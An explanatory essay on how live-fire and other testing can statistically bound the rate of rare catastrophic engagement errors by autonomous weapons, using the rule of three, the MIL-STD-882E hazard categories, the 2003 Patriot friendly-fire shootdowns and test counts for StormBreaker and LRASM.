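# How far testing can bound the rate of rare, catastrophic errors by autonomous weapons

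## What does it mean to claim that an autonomous weapon rarely fails?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator (U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the intended target. The weapon may have to detect an object, track it, identify it, rank it against other objects and time the shot. A person still activates the weapon but may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

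Autonomous weapons have been in use since at least 1980, when the Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, entered American service. In its automatic mode, a radar searches for fast incoming objects, a computer uses their speed and course to determine whether they threaten the ship, and the gun fires at those that do. A sailor at a console can stop it. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area searching for radar signals that match its stored library. When it finds a match, it dives on the transmitter without anyone having chosen that particular radar as a target.

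The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, in common shorthand, a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" if an operator can watch and halt the attacks (as with Phalanx), and "out of the loop" if nobody can (as with Harpy). The directive counts the last two kinds as autonomous.

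A weapon that navigates by itself is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that American forces used against Iran in February 2026, as navigating autonomously towards a target. Whether LUCAS is an autonomous weapon depends on who or what picks the target. An autonomous weapon also does not have to contain artificial intelligence.

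Governments have argued for more than a decade about how to describe these weapons in international rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by a United Nations expert group, is close to the American wording. It describes weapons and components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that late changes had weakened it.

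### How armed forces test weapons

Armed forces test a weapon in several ways before they rely on it. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the United States does this.

Contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing before initial production or deployment to get feedback on the design. Engineers learn what the weapon can do, fix what doesn't work and test again. The government conducts operational testing before full-rate production to assess whether the weapon is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Testers have traditionally used weapons from the first small production batches. Live-fire testing, as American law defines it, examines the survivability and lethality of a system in its combat configuration. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university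 (DAU), live-fire testing focuses mainly on vulnerability and on casualties among the weapon's own users.

In the wider, everyday sense, a live-fire trial is any trial with the real weapon on a range rather than a simulated one, including trials during developmental or operational testing. This sense is the useful one for counting a weapon's errors, because live-fire testing in the legal sense is not chiefly a search for attacks on the wrong target. Such trials are expensive, and a program that uses a missile, a target drone and a day of range time on each shot can afford tens of shots but seldom thousands.

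### Two claims in one phrase

When an official reports after such a program that the weapon "rarely fails", this could mean either that the weapon usually does its job or that it almost never attacks the wrong thing. The directive applies the word "failure" to any loss of intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, jamming, a decoy or a mistake by the crew, so the word covers both a missile that drops harmlessly into the sea and one that flies on and sinks a ferry.

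Only the sinking of the ferry is a catastrophic engagement error, meaning an attack that no commander intended, on friendly forces, civilians or a neutral party, with grave or escalatory consequences. The failure rate here, p, is the probability of such an error per exposure unit, which could be a shot or an hour spent armed, for example. For now, the unit is one shot.

In a hypothetical test series, testers fire a missile 30 times. It hits the intended target 27 times, misses three times and never attacks anything else. A missile with a true hit rate of 75% would score 27 or more hits in fewer than 4% of such series, so the testers have fair grounds for saying that this missile's hit rate is higher than 75%.

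The missile attacked no wrong targets in thirty shots, but that record establishes much less. A missile that attacks the wrong target once in a hundred shots, on average, has a 74% chance of firing thirty shots without such an error. The chance is 97% for a missile that errs once in a thousand shots, and practically 100% for one that errs once in a million. Over a war of ten thousand shots, the three missiles would commit, on average, a hundred errors, ten errors, and one hundredth of an error. Thirty shots without an error therefore do little to distinguish these missiles, even though they pose very different risks to their owners and to people nearby.

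Misses are common, so they appear in the record and testers can count them. An error that happens once in a thousand shots will usually not appear at all, so testers can't use its absence to tell the missile from a far safer one.

There are often fewer trials of a rare error than test shots. A shot counts as a trial only if the weapon could commit the error and someone scores its behaviour. Range officers normally clear the area of people and stray vessels before anyone fires. If the missile's seeker encounters only the intended target, the shot tests the missile's accuracy but not its ability to tell a warship from a ferry, so thirty such shots include no trials of the rare error.

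Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that even a rare failure of an autonomous weapon could do extensive damage. A person who must approve every attack can stop a malfunctioning weapon before it does further damage. Without such a person, in Scharre's most extreme case, the weapon continues to attack inappropriate targets until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre grants that humans make mistakes too, and his argument concerns the damage from a failure, not how often failures occur. But it explains why a failure rate that would be tolerable in a semi-autonomous weapon may be too high in an autonomous one.

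### What a clean record rules out

A die illustrates how much a tester can infer from a clean record. Suppose the die sits inside a closed box, and the tester does not know how many faces it has or whether any are red. She can shake the box, and a light accurately indicates whether the die has landed on red. Each shake is a trial, red represents the catastrophic error, and the share of red faces is the failure rate p.

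She shakes the box twenty times and never gets red. If the box held an ordinary six-sided die with one red face, this would happen only 2.6% of the time, which is five-sixths multiplied by itself twenty times. She can reasonably reject that possibility. A twenty-sided die with one red face would produce the same result 36% of the time, so she cannot reject that one. If the chance of red on each shake were about 14%, or one in seven, twenty shakes without red would happen 5% of the time. That 14% is her confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the trials do not rule out at a stated confidence, in this case 95%.

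The bound is the highest value of p that the tests do not exclude, rather than an estimate of p. Twenty clean shakes do not exclude a die with some red faces, but they are also compatible with a die that has none. For the thirty missile shots, if all of them really were trials of the error, the bound is about 9.5%, or nearly one wrong attack in ten shots. The shots alone do not exclude a rate that high, though no sensible person would guess that the missile is that bad.

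The 95% figure is a property of the method. If many testers, each with a different box, shook twenty times and calculated a bound by the same rule, on average at least 95 in every hundred would get a bound no lower than the true share of red faces in their own box. The rest would get a bound that was too low because of a lucky run, and they could not tell this from their results.

The probability that a die, or a weapon, is safe after a clean test depends partly on how common safe ones were before the test, so it can differ greatly from the 95% confidence figure. Suppose a sack holds a thousand six-sided dice, of which 990 are bad, with one red face, and ten are good, with none. Testers roll every die twenty times. All ten good dice and, by luck, about 26 of the bad ones never show red. A die with a clean record from this sack therefore has about a 72% probability of being bad, although its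 record excludes a one-in-six failure rate at better than 95% confidence. If the sack had held 990 good dice and ten bad ones, a die with the same record would almost certainly be good.

Two weapons with identical test results have the same confidence bound on their failure rates, but one may be more likely to be safe than the other. Calculating the probability that a weapon is safe requires knowing or assuming something about it before the first trial, which the test results don't provide.

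A simpler mistake is to hear "95% confidence" and not ask what failure rate it refers to. A tester can be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than one shot in seven, but a weapon that erred nearly that often would be appalling.

### Three assumptions

Every bound of this kind assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays fixed, and that the trials sample the situations in which people will use the weapon. These assumptions can be taken for granted with a die in a box, but each can be false for a weapon.

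Trials are independent if, for a given failure rate, the result of one does not change the probability of failure in the next. Thirty shots at the same target, on the same afternoon and in the same light, may be closer to one independent trial than to thirty. Copies of the same program also tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same situation. Scharre points out that if every fielded weapon of a type has the same flaw, large numbers of them could fail simultaneously. The errors would then come in clusters, which a low average failure rate does not rule out.

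A fixed failure rate first requires that the weapon itself stay the same. Developmental testing exists to change the weapon, so a successful shot before a redesign is strictly evidence about a different missile. GAO describes a policy of integrated testing, under which developmental and operational testers share their data and may be able to cut the dedicated operational tests at the end. This is sensible for many purposes, but the pooled shots count in full toward a bound on p only if the changes made between them left the failure rate the same, and a repair that fixes one fault can introduce another. The same doubt applies to each software update in service, and the American directive calls for further testing after such changes.

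The third assumption concerns the operational profile, the mix of situations that the weapon meets in use and the frequency of each. Scharre defines the probability of failure as the likelihood that a system behaves contrary to its operators' intentions "in a particular environment", so a failure rate depends on both the weapon and its surroundings. A missile that almost never errs over open sea may err often in a crowded strait, and its overall rate depends on how often it is used in each place. According to Scharre, autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions but may fail badly outside the bounds of their programming. If testers draw their trials from normal conditions, the bound they calculate applies only to those conditions.

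A clean test record can still rule out high error rates. Twenty shakes without a red face ruled out the ordinary die with one red face, and a weapon that attacks the wrong thing in every third shot will soon do so in honest trials. But the errors that most worry commanders and civilians are much rarer than that, the trials are few, and an opponent in war has every reason to upset the assumptions behind them. What, then, can we conclude from a clean test record about how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing in war?

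## Which errors count as catastrophic, and what should they be counted per?

A failure rate is the number of errors divided by the number of exposure units. Two testers can watch the same trials and report very different rates if they count errors or exposure units differently.

### Kinds of wrong attack

Friendly fire hits the weapon's own side or its allies. An attack on civilians kills people whom the law of war protects and whom the commander did not want to harm. An attack on a neutral party, or on something the commander had left alone for fear of escalation, may widen the war even if it does little physical damage.

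A weapon may also continue an attack after its commander has called it off. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to find and sink an enemy warship. A ceasefire begins, the recall signal fails, and the munition sinks the ship an hour later. This case stretches the definition of a catastrophic engagement error, because the target is an enemy. It still counts because no commander intends the attack when it happens, and sinking a warship during a ceasefire can restart a war.

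It makes sense to report a separate rate for each kind of error, since people use the numbers differently. A commander planning for friendly fire wants to know how many losses to expect. For an attack that could bring another state into the war, the chance of it happening even once is more useful. Some events are errors of two kinds, such as a drone strike on a neutral country's ferry, so testers should say whether they count them twice.

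The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy uses a broader term, "unintended engagement". It covers force that harms people or damages objects that the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It has no threshold of severity, so accidentally destroying an empty shed would qualify. It also covers two different faults, choosing the wrong target and harming too many bystanders while attacking the right one. The directive separately requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that its commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator.

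### How the Pentagon grades hazards

The directive refers developers to the Department of Defense's general safety standard for military equipment, *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). Engineers who follow it give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, then look up the combination in a matrix to find its risk level.

The highest of the four severity categories is also called Catastrophic. It applies to a mishap that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The next category, Critical, covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, and losses between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser harm.

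Under this standard, a single death is enough to make a mishap Catastrophic, so nearly every attack on the wrong people qualifies, and the death of one truck driver falls in the same category as the sinking of a full ferry. The standard does not account for escalation. If a drone wrecked a neutral navy's uncrewed $5 million patrol boat and hurt nobody, the mishap would be only Critical, although it might start a war. Programs can adapt the categories with formal approval, and a developer of autonomous weapons would have good reason to seek it.

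The probability levels matter more for the bottom of the fraction:

| Level | Example probability | For one item | For the whole fleet | Risk if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | Likely to occur often | Continuous | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Several times in its life | Frequent | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Likely at some time in its life | Several times | High |
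| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | So unlikely that one can assume it may not happen | Unlikely but possible | Medium |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning can move a hazard into it.

Most of the numbers come from an example in a non-binding appendix. The main text says only that "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and it requires each program to document its own numerical definitions. The appendix lists several possible denominators, including missile firings, flight hours, years of service and the life of one item, so a hazard rated "Remote" could be remote per firing or per year. "Remote" also covers a very wide range, from about two expected errors to two thousand over two million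 exposures.

Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the Pentagon amended the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. The amendment, Change 1, added a definition of civilian harm and brought civilian-harm requirements into the safety process. The plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, which is directly relevant to failed recalls. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to a briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. A U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 still applies 882E with Change 1, so the amended version appears to remain in force.

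### Errors that are hard to score

Friendly fire is usually the easiest error to recognise, because armed forces know which aircraft and vehicles are their own and notice when one is missing. Investigators may still struggle to work out why the error happened.

Attacks on civilians are harder to score because whether a target is lawful often depends on facts that its appearance does not show. A truck may be carrying grain or ammunition. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. A neutral flag normally protects a merchant ship, but the ship can lose that protection if it performs military tasks for the enemy. Lawful and unlawful targets may look the same on camera, so a scorer who has only the image cannot tell whether the attack was an error.

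NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The article does not attribute the strike to an autonomous weapon, but suppose that one had hit such a school. It might have aimed at the base and missed, mistaken the school for part of the base, or hit exactly the building that a commander had wrongly marked as military. All three would be catastrophic for the children, but in the last case the commander intended an attack on that building, so the error lies in the targeting information and not in the weapon's choice. To tell these cases apart, the scorer needs the orders and the weapon's internal records as well as the wreckage.

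The count also depends on the definition of harm. Change 1 defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects, and adds that the Pentagon considers other effects on civilian life "to the extent practicable". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticises similar wording in Pentagon policy because it creates several levels of harm and because harm occurs even when nobody observes it. A wartime count of failures is therefore a minimum. If investigators find only half of the wrong attacks, the true failure rate is twice the recorded one.

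Testers on a range avoid much of this trouble by arranging the scene themselves, so they know which hull is a ferry and which is a warship. This makes scoring clear, but it leaves out ambiguous cases, where the weapon may err most. If testers include those cases, they have to score them by judgement, and their own mistakes can far outnumber the weapon's rare errors. If a weapon errs in one decision in ten thousand, and scorers wrongly mark one sound decision in a thousand as an error, then in a hundred thousand decisions they would record about ten real errors and about a hundred false ones.

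### Choosing the exposure unit

The shot is the natural unit on a test range. A rate per shot gives the chance that the weapon attacks the wrong thing when it fires. But it leaves out the times the weapon correctly held its fire, and it falls when legitimate targets are plentiful. A weapon that sinks two ferries and eight warships has erred in a fifth of its attacks, but the rate drops to one in fifty if it sinks 98 warships and still sinks two ferries.

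An error rate per engagement decision also covers the times when the weapon held fire. But a computer may reconsider a target many times a second, so developers need to specify whether a decision means one pass of the software or the final choice about a target.

An error rate per non-target object examined is the chance that the weapon attacks a given bystander it encounters. This rate is useful to a ferry captain who might encounter the weapon and to an engineer trying to improve its recognition software. Hours armed are easier to log, but an hour over a busy strait involves far more bystanders than an hour over empty ocean. A government cares about the rate per campaign, but a whole campaign is the hardest unit for testers to repeat.

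Failed recalls should be counted per recall order. Suppose commanders recall 50 of 5,000 flights, and in five of those 50 the weapon attacks anyway. That is one error per thousand flights, which sounds tolerable, but a commander who urgently needs to stop an attack has a 10% chance of failing.

### From a small rate to a campaign

Suppose a developer says that an armed drone attacks only one in a million of the non-target objects it examines. The drone examines 200 such objects an hour on two-hour flights, and the armed forces plan 5,000 flights.

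Each of the campaign's 5,000 flights involves 400 objects, which makes two million exposures. Multiplying by p gives two expected errors. The probability of completing the campaign with no catastrophic errors is (1 − p)²˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰, which is close to e⁻², or 13.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

If each exposure has probability p of an error, the expected number of errors in N exposures is pN. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or approximately 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. If copies of the same software fail together, the expected number is still pN, but the chance of at least one error is lower.

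The chance of an error depends mostly on the fleet's size and how often it flies. If the forces flew the drone only 100 times, the chance would be about 4%. For 5,000 flights to carry no more than a 1% chance of any error, the drone could attack no more than about one in 200 million non-target objects.

The developer can describe the same performance in several other ways. Two errors in 10,000 flight hours is one per 5,000 hours, and two in 5,000 flights is one per 2,500 flights. If half the flights end in an attack, the rate is one in 1,250 attacks. The developer could also get a much lower rate by counting video frames. If each object stays in view for ten seconds and the camera records 30 frames a second, the drone attacks a non-target once in 300 million frames. All of these figures are true, but the choice of unit doesn't change how safe the drone is.

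There are legitimate reasons to prefer a small unit. Engineers need to know how the recognition software performs on each object, and a rate per object can carry over to a place with more or less traffic, provided that the objects are equally hard to recognise. But the small rate misleads when people quote it without multiplying it by the number of objects. Someone who hears "one in a million" will probably assume the event does not happen, when in this example it happens twice.

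### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had crews, so it was not operating "out of the loop", but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, says that it worked largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software.

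On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (both dates from The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

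Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded query, a system known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The Board found that the version in use performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. According to The Register, the British account also cited inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado.

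The sensible count is two errors for the weapon, even if the transponder or the crew could be blamed, because the causes of failure in the Pentagon's directive include crew mistakes and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes, faulty interaction between people and machines. In another friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, without casualties according to the U.S. Army, but that is not evidence of how often Patriot attacks the wrong target.

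The denominator is more open to choice. The Board reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven engagements. The true number may be higher, since the Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15". During the 30-day war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) among some 60 Patriot fire units. The Board estimates that Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. The table assumes that there were five million observations and that every unit was on duty every day.

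| Exposure unit | Number | Rate with two errors | Example level in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 11 | 1 in 5.5 | Frequent |
| Fire unit on duty for a day | 1,800 | 1 in 900 | Occasional |
| Coalition sortie | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | Remote |
| Observation of a friendly aircraft | 5 million | 1 in 2.5 million | Improbable |

The same two shoot-downs are either Frequent (High risk under the standard's matrix) or Improbable (Medium risk), depending on the unit.

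The rate per engagement is the share of Patriot's targets that turned out to be friendly, about 18%. If the number of engagements was fifteen, the rate was 13%. This rate would have mattered to a crew about to fire, but it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Iraq had launched ninety ballistic missiles at defended areas, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have been about 2%.

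Pilots would care more about the rate per sortie, one in 20,500. That rate is an average over all coalition flights, some of which may never have come within range of a Patriot unit, so the risk to those that did could have been considerably higher. The rate per observation is useful to engineers and explains how the errors could happen. As the Board notes, with so many observations "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents".

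None of these rates measures what the armed forces gained from letting Patriot fire at aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was no reason to fire at any airplane because the Iraqi air force was grounded. On that view, errors should be counted per aircraft attacked, and the error rate is two out of two. Postol's objection is fair, but Patriot crews also had to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, so they could not ignore everything that was not a ballistic missile.

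Two errors are also too few to estimate any of the rates precisely. If errors occurred independently, a system that averaged six per campaign of this kind would commit two or fewer in about 6% of campaigns. A system that averaged 0.4 would commit two or more in about 6% of campaigns. The record of a whole war therefore leaves the underlying rate uncertain by more than a factor of ten, even if the next war resembles it. The Board noted one way the next war would probably differ. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile engaged, whereas Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks.

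### What a complete claim states

A claim about a weapon's failure rate has to specify the error, including who or what the weapon attacked and whether failed recalls count. It needs an exposure unit defined closely enough that two people would count the same number from the same recording. It should describe the conditions, such as weather, traffic, enemy countermeasures and software version. It must also give a confidence level and state how many of the weapons the armed forces will use and how heavily. A footnote in MIL-STD-882E similarly advises defining the size of the fleet.

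A complete claim about the drone might read as follows. With 95% confidence, the drone, running its current software, attacks no more than one in every million civilian vessels it examines in daylight, over open sea and without jamming. If the fleet makes 5,000 two-hour flights in those conditions and examines 200 civilian vessels per flight hour, it will attack at most two of them on average. A minister who hears only the rate cannot tell whether to expect two such attacks or practically none.

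## How many trials without a failure would be enough?

Suppose testers want to show that a weapon attacks the wrong thing no more than once in 10,000 shots. They plan to keep firing until they have enough shots without an error, so they need to know how many that takes.

If the failure rate is p, each trial has a probability of 1 − p of passing without an error. For independent trials these probabilities multiply, so the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

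(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is −2.996, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

After n trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 shots therefore takes about 30,000 shots without an error.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is popular in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation that has had no complications so far, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30 trials the rule gives 10%, against an exact bound of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks as the trials increase. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, as Jovanovic and Levy state in *A Look at the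 Rule of Three* (1997), and this is the condition that matters most for weapons.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |
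| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | about 6.3 billion |

Accepting a lower confidence level does little to reduce the number of trials needed. Testers need 1.6/p trials without a failure for 80% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%, a difference of less than a factor of three. Tolerating an error rate ten times higher cuts the number of trials by a factor of ten. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software that learns by trial and error, likewise treats the acceptable failure rate as a separate choice, based on how much risk the users will accept.

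### What an error costs

If the weapon errs during the test, the testers can still calculate a bound. They look for the failure rate at which they would see that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time, a method named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. For one error, they add the probability of a clean run to the probability of exactly one error:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For small p, the test needs n ≈ 4.7/p trials if one error occurs and n ≈ 6.3/p if two occur. One error in a test of the 1-in-10,000 claim adds about 17,000 shots to the requirement.

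Before they start, the testers also have to decide how many errors they will allow. Suppose they plan a clean run of 3/p shots, see one error, and then extend the test to 4.7/p shots, passing the weapon if it makes no more errors. A weapon that errs exactly at the forbidden rate has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a further 2.6% chance of passing through the extension. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the testers can no longer claim 95% confidence.

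In practice, almost any developer would repair a weapon that had attacked a ferry. The shots fired before the repair would no longer count in full, so a strict tester would start again from zero, even if the error came on shot 29,000.

### Good weapons often fail the test

A weapon that errs at exactly the rate p has only a 5% chance of completing 3/p trials without an error, as intended. But the test also fails many weapons that are safer than required. A weapon twice as safe as required would average 1.5 errors during the test, so its chance of passing is e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%. A weapon ten times as safe as required has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon must be about 58 times as safe as required.

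A weapon that is twice as safe as it needs to be will still fail a test that allows no failures nearly four times out of five, so failing the test is weak evidence that a weapon is worse than claimed.

Testers can make a safe weapon more likely to pass by allowing some errors, but the test must then be longer. If they allow one error in 4.7/p trials, a weapon ten times as safe as required passes 92% of the time, instead of 74% with no errors allowed. For a weapon only twice as safe as required to pass 95% of the time, they must allow 22 errors in about 31/p trials, which is more than 310,000 shots for the 1-in-10,000 claim. A plan that lets a missile attack 22 wrong targets would also be hard to defend in public, even if those targets were empty hulls on a test range.

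### What forty shots can establish

Forty live-fire trials is a realistic number for a modern guided weapon. StormBreaker (SDB II) is an American glide bomb with a seeker that can find moving targets in bad weather. By May 2018, its contractor-led developmental testing had included 40 tests against moving and stationary targets, eight of them repeats, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

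If a weapon completed forty trials without a catastrophic engagement error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, which is about one wrong attack in 14 shots. An army that planned to fire a thousand of these weapons could not rule out 72 wrong attacks from the trials alone.

In later StormBreaker tests, the Air Force dropped all 31 weapons it had available, then released 59 from F-15E fighters in operational testing between June 2018 and May 2019. The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024) reports 138 developmental and operational flight tests before the Air Force approved the bomb for the F-15E. If all 138 had tested the same design without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.1%.

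The useful number of trials is probably smaller, partly because developmental tests include bombs that engineers later changed. DOT&E's *SDB II* lists 43 of the 59 operational releases in the normal attack mode, in which the bomb uses its seeker to find and classify a target. In the other 16, the bomb flew to given coordinates or followed a laser beam, so it had much less opportunity to choose the wrong target itself. Forty-three trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 6.7% on the failure rate. Scorers also marked three of the 59 weapons as ["no tests"](DOT&E).

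Other programs fire fewer shots. LRASM is an American anti-ship missile that flies to a set point by GPS and then uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship. The Navy and Air Force fired eight in free-flight tests in fiscal year 2018, according to DOT&E. In fiscal year 2024 the Navy fired five, four of them in one salvo at a single moving target, so those four were hardly independent trials. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* describes the conditions of these shots as "benign" and reports that lethality data from the fifth were lost because of faulty instruments.

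Money is only one reason for these small numbers. StormBreaker completed two successful operational tests from the Navy's F/A-18E/F in fiscal year 2024 and none from the F-35B or F-35C. DOT&E blames the delays partly on limited access to test ranges and on software that did not work together. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E concedes that live operational testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible".

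### The price of one in ten thousand

The US Navy requested $906.8 million for 177 LRASMs in its 2027 budget, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Expands Long-Range Maritime Strike Strategy with Nearly $1B LRASM Procurement*. The Air Force wanted $738 million for 156, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. At the other end of the market is the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM), for which Congress appropriated $656 million to buy 3,010, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Budgets $55 Million for Extended Range FAMM in Fiscal 2027*. Dividing each budget by the number of missiles gives a rough price per shot:

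| Missile | Price each | 40 shots | 29,956 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRASM, Navy request | $5.1 million | $205 million | $153 billion |
| LRASM, Air Force request | $4.7 million | $189 million | $142 billion |
| FAMM | $218,000 | $8.7 million | $6.5 billion |

These sums cover only the missiles, not the targets, aircraft, range or people who score the results. A very large order would presumably lower the price, but a modest discount would change little. *Navy Shoots Four LRASMs in 'Graduation Exercise'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a 2024 price of $3.24 million per missile. At that price, the LRASM test would still cost $97 billion. The two services together asked for 333 LRASMs for 2027, so at that rate the test would use up 90 years of purchases.

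Because the FAMM is cheap, the testing needed to support the claim looks almost affordable. A government that planned to buy hundreds of thousands of the missiles might consider spending $6.5 billion on tests. But if it planned to buy only 3,010, it would have to fire ten times as many missiles in tests as it kept for war.

Testers can sometimes learn what a missile would attack without destroying it. They could carry its seeker under an aircraft, fly over shipping lanes and record which vessels the software would have chosen. The developer of the armed drone in the previous section claims that it attacks no more than one in a million of the civilian vessels it examines. At 200 vessels an hour, three million error-free examinations would take about 15,000 flight hours, which a small fleet could manage. However, the same ferries would appear repeatedly, so there would be far fewer than three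 million independent trials.

A cautious government would also want a much lower error rate than one in a million. Keeping the chance of any wrong attack in the drone's 5,000-flight campaign to 1% requires a rate of no more than one in 200 million. To show that, the testers would need 600 million examinations without an error, or three million flight hours, which is 300 times the flying in the campaign itself. Whatever the unit of exposure, showing that a campaign has no more than a 1% chance of an error takes the equivalent of about 300 campaigns without one.

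### Choosing harder trials

Testers can find errors in fewer trials by concentrating on situations in which the weapon is likely to err. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this with software that had learned to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated human body standing. The balancing software fell about once in 110,000 randomly chosen starts. The researchers trained a second program on the failures of earlier, clumsier versions to pick starts that looked dangerous. Testing those starts found a fall about 3,100 times faster than random testing did, and a car crash 198 times faster.

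They could also estimate the overall failure rate from these selected trials by giving less weight to situations that were more common in testing than they would be in use. Suppose that storms make up 1% of a weapon's operational profile, and testers run 300 trials in storms and 300 in fair weather, all without a failure. The storm trials bound the failure rate in storms at about 1%, so storms contribute no more than about one error in 10,000 shots overall.

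The 600 trials can replace the 30,000 only if the testers already know that the weapon practically never errs in fair weather. Fair weather makes up nearly the whole profile, and the 300 trials there only bound the error rate at 1%, far above the one in 10,000 that the testers want to claim overall. Uesato and colleagues depend on similar knowledge, because they assume that the finished software fails in ways related to its earlier versions. Searching for hard cases is an excellent way to find faults, but finding none supports a low rate only if the testers have good reason to think that they searched in the right places.

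### Software too reliable to measure

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this arithmetic to life-critical software, such as programs that control aircraft or arm nuclear warheads. Designers had historically wanted such systems to have a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing could confirm that a system met this target.

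Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program's output for a given input is either right or wrong, but the world supplies inputs unpredictably, so the rare inputs that trigger a bug arrive at random.

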